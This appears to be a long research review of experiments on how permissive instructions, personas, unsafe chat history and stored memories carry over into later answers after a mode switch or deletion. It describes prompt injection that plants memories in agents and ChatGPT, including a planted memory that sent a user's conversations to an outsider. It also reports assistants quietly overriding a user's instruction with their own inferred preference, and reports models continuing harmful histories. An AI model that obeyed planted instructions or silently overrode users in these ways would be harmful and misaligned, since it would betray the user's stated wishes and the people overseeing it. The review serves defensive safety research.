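It is reasonable to infer that a user's preferences can survive deletion in the same ways as facts, because those ways don't depend on the kind of information involved. Anthropic lists communication preferences and working style among the things Claude remembers. *Graph-Based Personalized Memory for LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, says that a claim in a user's profile may stay active after the system has removed the conversation it came from. "Wants nothing toned down" could be such a claim. If ChatGPT can still name a user's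 illness two days after a reset, it could presumably still repeat that preference.

But an assistant that can recall the sentence may still not act on it. The auditors asked for each fact by name, and a request for a story about a lost fox is much less likely to make the assistant retrieve a note about gore. Even if the note reaches the model, a gory story reaches the user only if the note outweighs the strict mode's instructions and the story passes any filter. How far stored memories loosen refusals is a separate experimental question. The provider may also never have saved the permission, since Anthropic excludes anything that violates its usage policy from Claude's memory.

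A persona might in one respect survive deletion more easily than a fact. A passport number with a missing digit is useless, but a vague note that the user likes cruel villains could be enough to make a story darker. When Saleh and colleagues left one part of a code out of memory, no model recovered the whole code, but the other parts still appeared in 66% to 100% of cases. An audit that counts only exact matches would score this as a perfect deletion.

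The training chats in FORGETMENOT drew on topics and tasks that included role-play and sexually explicit content. After the deletion, the testers could have checked whether those chats still affected responses by asking the same accounts for a bedtime story and comparing it with one from a new account.

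## Experiments within one conversation: revoked instructions, personas and unsafe history

If the thriller writer turns off the permissive setting and stays in the same chat, the eleven chapters and the requests that produced them are still in the model's input. Researchers have studied parts of this situation in experiments where they control exactly what the model reads. They have withdrawn an instruction partway through a conversation, dropped a persona from the system prompt, and continued conversations that had already turned harmful. Few of these experiments involve content rules, so their relevance depends on how closely each change resembles a mode switch.

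### Rules that outlast their withdrawal

Suppose a user asks a coding assistant to include an extra function called "audit_log" in every program, then later withdraws the request. If the next program still includes the function, the withdrawn request is still affecting the assistant's output. *Dead Text or Binding Clause?* (Zhu, 2026) calls this a relapse and describes ReBIND, a method for measuring it.

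ReBIND estimates two quantities for each rule:

adherence = P(answer follows the rule | all the instructions)

effect = adherence − P(answer follows the rule | the same instructions with this rule blanked out)

ReBIND blanks out a rule by replacing it with neutral text of the same length, so that only the content changes. As with the carryover effect, the subtraction removes what the model would have done anyway. If adherence is high and the effect is near zero, the rule is redundant, and if both are low, the model is not following it. After a mode switch, a tester could blank out the old permissive request and check whether the answers change.

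To measure relapse, Zhu wrote dialogues around 67 short Python problems. The user asked for two, five or eight empty extra functions, then withdrew one of the requests, either immediately or after unrelated messages. The model then wrote a single program, which was automatically checked for the withdrawn function. A model would almost never write an empty function with that name unprompted, so the baseline is close to zero and the relapse rate approximately equals the carryover effect.

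When unrelated messages came before the withdrawal, Qwen3-8B, a small open model, relapsed in 1.1% of cases with two functions, 23.8% with five and 40.3% with eight. Its relapses began immediately after the withdrawal and did not become more frequent over the next few turns. Two stronger models, Qwen3-max and Kimi K2.7-code, never relapsed in about 600 attempts each.

These figures may overstate the risk for a mode switch, because a change of mode is usually simpler than the task tested here. With eight functions, seven requests remained in force, so the model had to exclude one name from a list of very similar ones. The figures may also understate the risk, because the dialogues contained only the user's messages until the final program. The model therefore had no earlier programs of its own to imitate, whereas the thriller chat already has eleven chapters.

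Zhu also compared several ways of announcing the withdrawal. Qwen3-8B relapsed in 13.5% of cases with no note and 14.0% with an irrelevant one. A one-sentence note that the rule no longer applied reduced the rate to 8.7%, and a sentence about what to do instead reduced it to 4.7%. When the software rewrote the dialogue as a single list of current rules, the model never relapsed in 378 attempts, but 6.0% of its answers had broken formatting, up from 0.2%. For a mode switch, this favours a notice that states the new rules over one that only announces the end of the old ones, though replacing the old text prevented relapse better than either.

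### Knowing that a rule has ended

Varshney and Yadav's *StateWise* (2026) came closer to an ordinary chat, because the model answered throughout the conversation and could see its earlier answers. They gave Llama-3.1-8B formatting rules, such as using only capital letters or ending with a fixed phrase, then changed or withdrew some of them. In 240 dialogues, the model still followed 11% of the rules it should have dropped, averaged over the later turns. Without any such instructions, it met each of the rules they counted less than 5% of the time, so the conversation history probably accounts for at least six of the 11 percentage points.

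The model also followed fewer of the rules still in force as the conversation went on, from 89% on the first turn to 65% by the eighth. When Varshney and Yadav told it to write out the current rules before each answer, it did worse on both revoked and current rules. It followed 16% of the revoked rules and 59% of the current ones, compared with 79% of current rules overall without the list. The list it wrote was exactly right 0.3% of the time. Users therefore have little reason to trust a small model's answer about which rules now apply.

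Supplying a correct list did not solve the problem either. On a second set of dialogues, with six further kinds of rule, the relapse rate was 13.0% without a list and 14.8% with a list of current rules. When the list also named the withdrawn rules under a "do not follow" heading, the rate rose to 38.0%. This resembles Ohrimenko's finding that a request to forget a fact can make it resurface. Mentioning an old rule isn't always harmful, since Zhu's short note about a withdrawn rule did help. But that work used different models and tasks, and one sentence is a much weaker reminder than a full list of forbidden behaviour repeated on every turn.

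Varshney and Yadav also trained Llama to keep the list itself, and on familiar kinds of rules it got the list exactly right on 92% of turns. But its relapse rate on the second set of dialogues rose from 13.0% to 24.6%. The model had learned to record that a rule was over, but not to stop following it. The researchers then trained it on pairs of its own answers, most of which contrasted an answer that followed a withdrawn rule with one that didn't. Relapse fell to 9.4%, below the original rate, but the model lost 6.5 points on a standard test of following instructions in a single message.

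In *When Instructions Change*, Yang (2026) trained larger models too and got broader gains. In 30-turn training dialogues, simulated users added, replaced, suspended and revoked instructions. The models learned to write down the state of each instruction before answering, and the training penalized answers that still followed expired instructions. Across nine measures from five public benchmarks, average scores rose by 6.4 points for a model with 4 billion parameters, 10.3 for one with 8 billion and 12.7 for one with 32 billion. On a benchmark whose rules change during the conversation, the original 32-billion-parameter model lost 32.5 points over 30 turns, while the trained version lost 3.0.

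These gains don't measure how much better the models became at dropping old rules. Yang gives no separate relapse rate, and most of the improvement could come from remembering the rules that still apply. Some relapses also can't be detected. If a user lifts a ban on the first person, an answer without the word "I" could mean that the model is still obeying the ban or that it had no reason to use the word. Such bans made up 37.8% of the expired instructions in Yang's data. A withdrawn permission is easier to test, because gore in the fox story would be visible in the text.

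### Personas that fade and personas that lose their place

A persona affects nearly everything an assistant writes, so it might be harder to drop than a formatting rule, but it is also hard to keep. In *Persistent Personas?*, Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025) assigned eight fictional characters, including HAL 9000 and the vampire Lestat, to seven models and ran dialogues of more than 100 exchanges. Half of the dialogues were interviews with the character, and the other half were ordinary requests, such as asking for a recipe or a travel plan. The researchers cut each dialogue off at ten points, from the start to the end, and asked the model the same test questions after each cut.

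The models' answers reflected their assigned personas less as both kinds of dialogue went on, and the decline was faster when the user was asking for practical help. By the end, software that looks for characteristic word patterns found 41% fewer differences between answers given with a persona and those the same model gave without one. Larger models kept more of the persona but still lost some of it. All the dialogues fit within the models' context windows, so the persona description stayed in the input throughout.

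Models with a persona initially answered harmful questions more often than models without one, but they refused more of these questions as the dialogue went on, moving towards the no-persona baseline. For example, the Lestat persona at first answered a question about how to kill someone painfully, but refused it after 102 exchanges. The interviews also made the models refuse more harmless questions.

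This is mildly reassuring, since a permissive character may fade by itself. However, Luz de Araujo and colleagues kept the character in the system prompt throughout, so they did not test a switch. Their transcripts also consisted mostly of harmless talk about favourite books or shortbread, which gave the models few examples of rule-breaking to copy. Fading would be a problem where the strict mode is itself a persona, as with Grok's Good Rudi.

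In February 2026, a personal agent named Paul, which ran on Claude Opus 4.5, answered its user's greeting as if Paul were somebody else. Fraile Navarro (2026), in *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?*, traced this to the software around the model, which put Paul's description in the system prompt when a session began but left it out whenever the session resumed. The model could still read its earlier conversation as Paul, so this was an accidental test of what happens when a persona's description is removed but the transcript remains.

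Fraile Navarro recreated the fault with the same model. Each session included one to 15 automated check-ins, which prompt the agent to see whether anything needs doing, followed by a message from a person. None of the 20 sessions with the description in the system prompt on every turn went wrong, compared with 37 of the 40 that had it only at the start. In the failed sessions, the agent answered with the code for a routine check-in, failed to recognize that someone was writing to it on the chat service Discord, or referred to Paul as a third party. A single check-in was enough to cause the fault, and restoring the description fixed it in all ten sessions where Fraile Navarro tried this.

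By contrast, when a conversation with a person, rich in references to the persona, replaced the check-ins, the agent treated Paul as someone else in none of 20 sessions, even though the description was missing. A transcript can apparently sustain a persona for a while, depending on what the latest messages contain. The thriller chat ends with a chapter in full voice, so it resembles the conversation more than the check-ins.

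Even so, some agents in those 20 sessions may have stopped being Paul. In another test, ten agents without the description also chatted normally, but all ten called themselves Claude when Fraile Navarro asked who was speaking, so a tester can't judge from a normal tone which persona is active. The sessions with the persona-rich conversation did not include that question.

Paul was also no more permissive than Claude, and Fraile Navarro did not measure safety. The fault removed a persona without adding a strict rule against it. A real mode switch would normally add such a rule, which should make the old persona easier to drop.

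In *Modeling Complex Behaviors*, Jia, Jia and colleagues (2026) instructed Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small model that handles text and images, to adopt one personality, then told it to switch to another later in the same conversation. The old personality still influenced its answers. But the first instruction and the replies it produced both remained in the transcript, so either could have caused the effect. The tests also measured personality traits and performance on image tasks, not refusals.

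### Safety in conversations that have already gone wrong

The strongest evidence that a bad history has lasting effects comes from *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (Salmani and Lewis, 2026), which tested three open models with two harmful requests, one for specialized medical advice and one about building weapons. A second copy of each model played a user who kept pursuing the same goal, and the Llama Guard classifier marked every reply as safe or unsafe.

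At first, 85% to 100% of the replies were safe. By turn 11, the assistant's sixth reply (user messages also count as turns), the share had fallen to 38% to 61%. One set of branching conversations with Llama-3.2-3B, for example, ended at about 45%. In separate conversations that ran to turn 101, the share fell to 15% to 44%.

In the longer conversations, the simulated user's messages generally became safer while the assistant's replies became less safe. After 30 to 40 turns, the classifier rated about half or more of the user's messages as safe, yet the replies did not recover, as they should have if only the latest message mattered. Salmani and Lewis suggest that earlier requests and concessions, still in the transcript, made further ones more likely.

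That is plausible, but their experiment can't isolate it. A message such as "And what comes after that?" looks harmless by itself but may still be a request for the next step in building a weapon. The user never gave up the original goal, and no new rule was introduced. The number of turns, the user's requests and the model's concessions increased together. Llama Guard may also have rated borderline replies more harshly when the conversation around them was worse. The study is good evidence that safety declines under pressure, but weaker evidence that it stays low after the pressure ends.

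In *DailySafe*, Deng, Rong and colleagues (2026) found much more flexible behaviour in stronger models. Their benchmark covers everyday tasks in which an earlier detail makes a later step dangerous, such as cutting salad on a board that has held raw chicken. For 60 of these tasks, they edited one earlier user message so that the risk was either present or absent, and kept the final request, the images and the assistant's previous replies the same. In one pair, a user wants to drive into a garage with 2.10 metres of clearance, and the vehicle is either 2.26 or 2.00 metres high.

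Four models answered both versions three times. The table shows how often they told the user to go ahead and, when they intervened, how often they told the user to go ahead in the matching version without the risk.

| Model | Go-ahead, risk present | Go-ahead, risk absent | Interventions that became go-aheads |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 17.2% | 85.0% | 82.6% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 3.3% | 73.3% | 72.4% |
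| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 6.7% | 71.1% | 69.6% |
| Kimi-K3 | 12.2% | 84.4% | 82.8% |

Changing one detail therefore reversed most of the advice. In half of the pairs, the assistant's earlier replies were only neutral acknowledgements, yet the go-ahead rate still rose by 57 to 66 points, so the effect did not depend on the assistant having said anything substantial. Claude Opus 5.5 judged all the answers, including its own, but a bias would have to be very large to produce differences this large.

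The remaining 17% to 30% of interventions don't show restrictive residue. In the garage example, the transcript with the 2.00-metre vehicle never mentions a taller one, so no earlier danger could be influencing the model. It may be intervening out of caution or to check a measurement. To test for residue, Deng and colleagues would have to leave the 2.26-metre vehicle in the transcript and have the user report a change to a smaller one. The case of ChatGPT's image feature, which kept refusing harmless pictures after a request to remove a watermark, is closer to that test.

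### Descriptions, facts and the model's own replies

The two results are compatible because the researchers changed different things. Deng and colleagues changed a fact and held the assistant's replies fixed, whereas Salmani and Lewis let the replies get worse while the user's goal stayed the same. A model could be good at using new facts and still tend to answer as it did in its last ten replies.

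The persona studies are consistent with this too. A persona description in the system prompt seems to lose influence as other text accumulates. The model's own replies may keep their influence, because each is an example of how to answer the next message. If so, a long thriller would be a problem mainly because of its chapters, and less because of the note that set up the narrator.

Only part of this explanation has direct support. Luz de Araujo and colleagues measured how the description fades. Fraile Navarro found that removing it may or may not end the persona, depending on the recent conversation. None of these studies isolated the effect of the model's own harmful replies. Characters lasted longer in interviews, where the replies were full of references to the character, but the user also kept asking about the character. Zhu's results also show that old replies aren't necessary, since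 a withdrawn instruction persisted in dialogues without them.

*History Anchors* (2026) provides the best evidence against a simple copying effect. It gave models 100 scenarios, each with a history of three harmful decisions and a choice of four next actions. With a neutral system prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 never chose an unsafe action. When the system prompt included one more sentence asking them to stay consistent with the earlier behaviour, they chose an unsafe action in 91% to 98% of cases.

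Strong models can evidently read a bad history without continuing it, but a short instruction can make them continue it. Changing the setting leaves the thriller writer's custom instructions in place, and if those include "keep the same voice throughout", they could have a similar effect. A strict rule would discourage this, but *History Anchors* doesn't establish which instruction a model would follow.

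The added sentence had less effect on smaller models from the same companies, raising the unsafe rate by only 14 points for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 3 for GPT-5.4 nano. This may be because these models were worse at applying the instruction. Even with the neutral prompt, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview chose an unsafe action 76% of the time and DeepSeek V4 Pro 48%. *History Anchors* treats this as a general bias towards escalation. If that is right, these two models would do much the same after a harmless history, so their failures would be part of the baseline rather than the carryover effect.

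### The missing experiment

No published study appears to have run the most direct test, which is to replace a permissive system prompt with a strict one, keep the transcript fixed, and count the answers that break the new rules.

Wang, Jian and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbreak Context Lingers*, came close to measuring a carryover effect. They stopped eight open-weight AI agents partway through tasks and continued each task twice from the same point. One continuation added a neutral reminder to review the remaining work, and the other added a reminder to consider safety and permissions as well. The earlier conversation contained either a jailbreak or harmless text in its place. Comparing those two histories under the safety reminder would give something very like a carryover effect.

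However, the main results combine the two histories. Among tasks that offered an unauthorized action, Qwen3-14B took it under both reminders in 85.7% of pairs, and Qwen3.6-27B did so in 1.0%. A safety reminder therefore can't be relied on to stop every open model. But if Qwen3-14B took the action just as often after the harmless text, the jailbreak had no effect on that rate. The reminder also turned success into failure on harmless tasks, in up to 13.1% of pairs depending on the model.

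*SafeCtrl-RL* (2026) describes the reverse switch. Its procedure uses a tuned system prompt to get a safer answer, then removes the prompt, keeps the answer in the history and queries the model again. But the second request includes an instruction to maintain the standards set earlier in the conversation. In *History Anchors*, an instruction of that kind changed the behaviour of four leading models almost completely, so this design can't separate the effect of the old answer from the effect of the instruction.

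A direct test of carryover would put the same strict system prompt above fixed transcripts of the thriller and the recipes, then compare the model's replies. Some of the new requests should ask for another explicit chapter and others for the fox story, because a model might refuse to continue the thriller but still carry its cruelty into a bedtime story. The test should also include the thriller with the permissive prompt still in place. If the model writes nothing there that the strict rules forbid, a clean result after the switch is little evidence that the strict prompt prevented carryover.

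Two more versions of the thriller would help identify whether the behaviour persists mainly because of the user's requests or the assistant's replies. One would keep the requests but replace the assistant's chapters with mild ones. The other would keep the chapters but blank out the requests for gore, as ReBIND does with single rules. If the first version removed most of the effect and the second didn't, the assistant's replies would be the main cause.

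If old replies turn out to carry permissive behaviour, an application could leave them out after a mode switch. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) compares answers with and without the assistant's earlier replies in the input. Answer quality was about the same for new, self-contained requests, which made up 36.4% of user messages in its sample of real conversations. The fox story would therefore probably be no worse without the old replies. The answer to a request to revise chapter eleven would be worse, but that may be acceptable under the strict rules.

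The test should include current large models, since the stronger models in Zhu's experiment never relapsed and results from small ones may not carry over. It should also compare placing the new rules at the top of the input with placing them after the old conversation. With about 210 answers per history, a tester would have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in rule-breaking from 1% to 6%. That assumes the answers are independent, so they should come from many transcripts rather than repeated use of one thriller.

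Developers can run this test without a provider's cooperation, because they can already choose the system prompt and supply the earlier messages. Long transcripts would make it more expensive than Zhu's, but Zhu's entire study cost $17.87 in model fees.

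## Experiments across sessions: memories that change later answers

When the thriller writer opens a new chat, the eleven chapters are no longer in the input, and only what the assistant saved or can look up still reaches the model. The assistant may have noted on its own that the user writes violent crime fiction. The user may have asked it to remember that nothing should be toned down. Or the assistant may have summarized someone else's document and stored a sentence from it as if the user had requested it. All of these are stored as text, but researchers have mostly studied ordinary history, deliberate set-up and outside text in separate experiments, and they measured different harms.

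### Ordinary notes that spoil unrelated answers

*PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examines two ways in which truthful, harmless memories can make an answer worse. In cross-domain leakage, a memory from one part of the user's life affects an answer about another, where it is irrelevant. For example, the thriller's cruelty could turn up in the fox story. In memory-induced sycophancy, the model shifts a factual answer towards a user's belief stored in memory. If a note records that the user thinks frightening stories toughen children up, and the user asks what is known about bedtime fears, the answer may play down the evidence against frightening stories.

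The researchers searched for test questions that would cause these failures. One model wrote a small set of memories and a question, three others answered, and a judge model scored how badly the memories distorted the answers. The search then produced variations on the pairs that caused the most distortion. The best variations also had to cause failures in three models not used in the search. The researchers added unrelated memories, for an average of ten per question, and people checked every pair for realism. The final set contained 200 questions for each failure and 100 for which the memories were useful, so that a model could not score well overall by ignoring memory.

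Eighteen models, each with the memories in its system prompt, answered every leakage and sycophancy question three times. A model failed a question if any of its three answers scored at least 3 on a scale of 1 to 5. The median failure rate was 53% for leakage and 97.8% for sycophancy, though the paper's summary gives the sycophancy rate as 97%.

Neither figure estimates how often memory spoils an ordinary chat, because the search selected questions that cause trouble. The three attempts also raise the rate. If a single answer fails with probability p, then

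P(at least one failure in three answers) = 1 − (1 − p)³

If the probability of a bad answer is the same for every question, a score of 53% corresponds to a probability of 22%. If a model instead fails the same questions every time, 53% of its answers are bad. The true share of bad answers for a model with the median score should lie between these values. For sycophancy, it should lie between 72% and 98%.

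The memories seem to have caused the leakage. When the researchers swapped them at random between questions, failures fell by a factor of 2 to 12, so the content of particular memories mattered more than having memories at all. Failure rates on the leakage questions were 4% for GPT-5.2, 18% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 86% for Grok 4. Grok's result matters most here because Grok has many modes, though Grok 4 is no longer current.

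*Beyond Similarity* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reused the questions with memory systems that fetch only the notes closest to each question. Llama 3.3 had failed 82% of the sycophancy questions in PersistBench. Here it failed 48% to 54%, depending on the memory system, and 18% without memory. Gemini 3 Pro's failure rate fell from 100% to between 36% and 44%, and was 20% without memory. Both the judge and the way of supplying memories had changed, so the size of the problem depends heavily on the method. But even in this milder test, memory roughly doubled sycophancy on average.

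Pulipaka and colleagues found that using a strict similarity threshold to fetch fewer notes reduced leakage from 50% to zero and sycophancy from 88% to 14%, but raised failures on questions that needed memory from 20% to 97%. When a separate model chose which notes to pass on, leakage fell only to 31% and sycophancy hardly changed.

PersistBench is relevant to mode switches because it is evidence that a stored note can affect an answer on another subject when nobody has asked about the note. This partly resolves a doubt left by the deletion audits, in which each fact was requested by name. However, the benchmark would count an out-of-place detective in a story about a fox as leakage, even though the detective breaks no content rule. Its failure rates therefore can't be used to measure carryover after a mode switch.

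### How a hobby can make a request look harmless

Guo, Guo and colleagues (2026) measured refusals directly in *When Personalization Legitimizes Risks*. In their opening example, a user who has told the assistant about hiking trips later asks a question about starting a fire. A model without memory refuses because the wording suggests a fire meant to do damage. The assistant with memory retrieves the hiking trips, takes the question to be about campfires and answers in detail. The memories are true, and nobody has tried to trick the assistant. The researchers call this "intent legitimation" because harmless background leads the model to assume a harmless purpose.

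They gave five models the same harmful requests with and without memories. The memories came from ten invented people's everyday conversations about work, hobbies and plans. Five memory systems stored and retrieved them, supplying three per request. An automatic detector counted answers as harmful if they accepted the request's premise and gave details someone could act on. The table shows the average share of harmful answers.

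| Model | Without memory | With memory (range over five systems) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14.5% | 24.5–29.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 23.1% | 26.8–29.7% |
| Qwen3-235B | 11.8% | 19.9–24.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 8.6% | 14.0–22.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 9.0% | 21.4–30.9% |

The increases ranged from about 4 to 22 percentage points. Mem0, which stores fairly abstract notes, had the smallest increase on four of the five models, while systems that keep detailed episodes tended to have larger increases. If the same holds for consumer assistants, retrieving passages from the thriller chat would be riskier than retrieving a saved note such as "writes crime thrillers".

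To find out which memories affect answers, Guo and colleagues added conversations about a single theme, such as money worries, illness or loneliness, and kept the harmful requests the same. With GPT-4o, harmful answers increased mainly when the theme matched the request. Conversations about money worries, for example, led to more harmful answers about financial wrongdoing but had little effect on unrelated categories. This suggests that memories weaken refusals by making related requests seem justified, and that extra text alone doesn't have this effect.

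Theme can't be the whole explanation, though. In the main experiment, the same model with the same memory system gave more harmful answers in all eight categories after ordinary conversations with no dominant theme. Those conversations may have covered enough subjects for the model to find some excuse to answer almost any request. The thematic test also used only two invented people per theme.

A further test used harmful requests rewritten to suit each character's life. Without memory, Qwen3-235B answered the rewritten requests about as often as the originals, but with memory it answered far more of them. The increase was largest for a character who had lost close relatives and friends and relied on the assistant for emotional support, and smallest for one who mostly discussed daily routines.

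In the proposed remedy, the assistant first identifies memories that might excuse the request, then receives a short reminder not to use personal information to justify anything unsafe. For GPT-4o-mini, this cut harmful answers from about 29% to just under 20% with two memory systems. That is below the 23.1% without memory, so the reminder must have done more than cancel the effect of the memories. Giving the same reminder to the model without memory would have shown how much of the improvement came from general caution. With a third system, harmful answers fell only to 24.1%, and the assistant also became noticeably worse at answering questions about the user's past.

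These results make the thriller writer's notes a plausible source of permissive residue in a new chat. The notes should matter most when the new request is also about violence or crime, because the model can then treat "this user is a novelist" as a reason to comply. They should matter less for the fox story. But the experiment compared memory with no memory under one set of rules, and the models it tested are now old. Under a strict mode that forbids graphic violence even in fiction, being a novelist would be a weaker reason to comply.

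### Context that a user sets up

A user can also supply such an excuse on purpose by mentioning a role or project in one conversation and relying on it in another. *Beyond Similarity* tested this with six models, three memory systems and OpenClaw, a personal agent that keeps notes and can operate other software. Each of the 750 test cases followed the style of the previous benchmark, with harmless-looking memories followed by a harmful request. Llama Guard judged the answers.

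According to Zhang and colleagues, the share of unsafe answers rose from 3.9% without memory to between 18.2% and 24.6% with it. Their results for the individual models give slightly different averages, 3.1% without memory and 19% to 23% with it. The share rose from zero to 11–14% for GPT-5.1 and from zero to 18–22% for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

One part of this comparison looks doubtful. For GPT-4o-mini, the rates with the three memory systems are 29.7%, 26.8% and 28.7%. These are identical to the rounded figures that Guo and colleagues reported for the same systems, although the two papers describe different judges. Without memory, the rate is 2.5% in this comparison and 23.1% in Guo and colleagues' paper. If the figures with memory came from the earlier paper and only the baseline was new, most of the increase for this model would come from changing the judge. Two of the three figures for Qwen3-8B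 are also nearly the same in both papers. The main finding doesn't depend on these two models, because without them the averages are still 2.8% without memory and 18% to 22% with it.

The experiment can't isolate the effect of the user's intention, because a planted hobby and a real one may produce the same note. The model can't distinguish them, so a provider can't protect the strict mode just by looking for suspicious memories.

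Another test in the same paper used memories that were closer to a persona. The researchers stored personality traits, such as impatience or a liking for minimal effort, and then gave the agent professional tasks with settings for logging, approval and undoing mistakes. Averaged over the models, the agent chose settings inappropriately in 39% of cases without memory and in 61% to 76% with it. (The introduction gives a baseline of 5.1%, which doesn't fit the detailed results.) Traits recorded in casual conversation had therefore made the agent less careful in professional tasks. A stored character who "never asks for permission" would plausibly have a similar effect, although nobody tested one.

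The proposed remedy, MemGate, is a small neural network between the memory store and the model. Like a semantic cache, ordinary memory search compares embeddings, in this case those of the question, q, and of each note, v:

similarity = q·v / (|q| |v|)

MemGate reads both embeddings and produces a third list of numbers, g, with values between 0 and 1. It multiplies the note's numbers by g, one by one, before calculating the similarity:

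gated similarity = q·(v ⊙ g) / (|q| |v ⊙ g|)

In a simplified case with two numbers per list, q is (1, 0) and v is (0.8, 0.6), so their ordinary similarity is 0.8. If g is (0.25, 1), v becomes (0.2, 0.6) and the similarity drops to 0.32, so other notes will probably rank above this one. The network learned when to do this from 1,640 artificial examples, each pairing a question with one suitable and one unsuitable memory.

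On OpenClaw with GPT-4o-mini, MemGate reduced unsafe answers from 16.8% to 4.4% and cross-domain leakage from 27.0% to 3.5%. Sycophancy fell only slightly, from 33.5% to 31.5%, compared with 25.0% without memory. MemGate added about an eighth of a second to a typical search, and the agent's score on a general memory test rose slightly.

MemGate couldn't enforce a mode switch without modification, because it scores a note based only on the question, not on which content rules apply. The note "Wants nothing toned down" is relevant to a story request in both the permissive and the strict mode, so the gate would give it the same score in each. Dividing the store by mode would fix this, as it would for a semantic cache.

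Some assistants may also override a new instruction because of what they have inferred about the user. *When History Overrides Intent* (2026) calls this "relational schema lock-in" and reports it in both public accounts and controlled tests. For example, if a writer asks for a gentle story but the assistant decides from past chats that the writer wants something darker, it could object, or it could quietly write the darker version, which is harder for a parent to notice. In the study, people whose assistant quietly substituted its own version still finished their tasks, but the results followed their instructions less faithfully. When the assistant openly resisted, more tasks went unfinished, but the work people did submit remained faithful to their instructions.

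### Rules planted by outsiders

In prompt injection, a model treats text from a web page, email or file as an instruction. If an agent saves that instruction, it can act on it long after the source is gone. *MemHarmBench* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 288 cases on two agents, OpenClaw and Claude Code, each running on two models. In one example, an outside note gave the wrong company as the recipient of a reimbursement. After the researchers removed the note and opened a new session, the agent still named that company in an otherwise normal expense summary.

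When the agent had retained a rule from outside content, it followed the rule in the new session 59% to 76% of the time. On average, it followed the rule, completed the task and showed no sign of trouble in 56% of the cases where it had retained a rule. A user who checked only whether the summary was complete would miss the error.

These rates apply only after the rule has entered memory, which the researchers made fairly easy. The first task asked the agent to adopt a working convention, and the researchers could prompt it once more if it had saved nothing. The figures therefore don't measure the risk of opening a random document. They are more useful for judging what a saved rule does later, because a persona or permission that a user deliberately saves is already in memory.

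The influence also lasted beyond the next session. In a separate test with Claude Code, the researchers inserted up to four unrelated sessions before the final task. When the rule had initially been saved, the rate at which the agent followed it fell from 70% to 60% with GPT-5 and from 62.5% to 50% with Gemini 2.5 Flash. Waiting, or chatting about other things for a few days, is therefore unlikely to remove the influence reliably.

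Another test includes the neutral comparison that the main one lacks. Claude Code, running on Claude Haiku 5.5, first saw a web page with either an ordinary image or one containing a planted preference. In a fresh session that carried over only the agent's own memory, it made the planted choice in 2.5% of cases after the ordinary image and 40% after the image with the planted preference. This 37.5-point difference has the same form as the carryover effect, although it concerns a ranking task rather than content rules. In six cases, the agent made the planted choice even though the judge had found no complete planted rule in memory. Some of these may be coincidences, but a memory check can evidently miss content that affects later choices.

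Memory in these experiments is often emptier than in a real account. *MemoryDojo* (2026) filled five memory systems with ordinary conversation before trying to plant content. Four of the systems stored the planted content in more than 95% of cases, about as often as without the earlier conversation, but it had less influence afterwards. A single permissive note may likewise have less effect in an account that also holds months of shopping lists and homework questions.

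### Memory, summaries and other carriers

*HarnessSafe* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares more ways of carrying state. A harness is the software around a model that stores its state, loads its tools and runs it step by step. The benchmark has 328 cases in seven families: memory (72 cases), reusable skills (84), tools (70), memories that the agent turns into skills (36), work handed to helper agents (30), session summaries (30) and files shared between workspaces (6). Each case specifies where the planted content enters, where it is stored, which boundary it must cross, which harmless task comes later and what counts as a violation.

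The boundary might be a new session, a restart or a summary. The later task must not repeat the planted instruction or authorize the harmful action. A run counts as a successful attack only if there is evidence that the violation happened, so an agent's statement that it will comply isn't enough. These standards are stricter than those in most of the experiments above.

Attack success rates ranged from 1.3% to 54.3% across 12 combinations of harness and model. Both extremes occurred in Claude Code, the lowest with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and the highest with MiniMax M2.5. Rates also differed between harnesses for the same model. Attacks on GPT-5.6 succeeded in 4.0% of cases in OpenAI's Codex and 16.9% in Claude Code. A low rate for a model in one application is therefore weak evidence that the rate will be low in another.

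*HarnessSafe* also scores how early each attack stopped, from 100 if the agent never touched the planted content to 0 for a complete attack. A run scores at least 60 unless the content crossed the boundary and the agent read it again. In the session-summary family, eight of the 12 combinations averaged below 60, and the lowest averaged 24, so in each of those eight some planted content must have survived the summary and reached the agent in the later task. The next section examines the opposite problem, where a summary drops a safety rule. The same summary could also keep a persona and lose the rule that limited it.

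The most useful result for mode switches comes from a matched experiment on 279 cases, using Claude Code with Claude Haiku 4.5. The full attack succeeded in 25.8% of cases (about 72 violations). When the researchers replaced the planted source with a harmless one and changed nothing else, the rate was 0.4%. When they planted the content but cleaned the carrier before the later task, it was 1.8% (five violations).

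This is good evidence that clearing content from the place where it is stored works. But the researchers knew where the content was because they had put it there, while the audits of ChatGPT and other assistants found facts that the assistants' memory pages didn't list. The cases also concern unauthorized actions by agents with very broad permissions, so the percentages wouldn't apply to a chatbot deciding whether to write a violent scene.

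### Planted memories in ChatGPT

Security researcher Johann Rehberger demonstrated the same persistence in ChatGPT, a consumer product. In May 2024, he reported to OpenAI that outside content could create false memories in ChatGPT. These memories then appeared in new chats. According to *ChatGPT: Hacking Memories with Prompt Injection*, a post on his blog Embrace The Red, OpenAI closed the report as a "Model Safety Issue" rather than treating it as a security vulnerability.

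Two later demonstrations had stronger effects. In Embrace The Red's *Sorry, ChatGPT Is Under Maintenance*, a planted memory made ChatGPT refuse every request in every new chat until the user found and removed it. This is restrictive residue in a live product, although a researcher caused it deliberately. In the other, a planted memory made ChatGPT send the user's later conversations to an outsider. Embrace The Red's *Spyware Injection Into Your ChatGPT's Long-Term Memory (SpAIware)* explains that OpenAI's September 2024 fix to the macOS app closed the route by which data left, but outside content could still write memories.

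The security company Tenable found a similar weakness and sent OpenAI a full report in December 2024. Tenable's *OpenAI ChatGPT “Command Memories” Injection via SearchGPT* rated it as medium severity and stated that six later requests for an update had received no reply and that no solution was in place. After a related report in April 2025, OpenAI improved its link checks and restricted prompts that a link could submit automatically, according to Tenable's *OpenAI ChatGPT Prompt Injection via ?q= Parameter in Web Interface*. In November 2025, Tenable's *HackedGPT* reported that planted memories continued to act across sessions and days. OpenAI had worked with Tenable to fix some of the problems, but several still affected ChatGPT with GPT-5.

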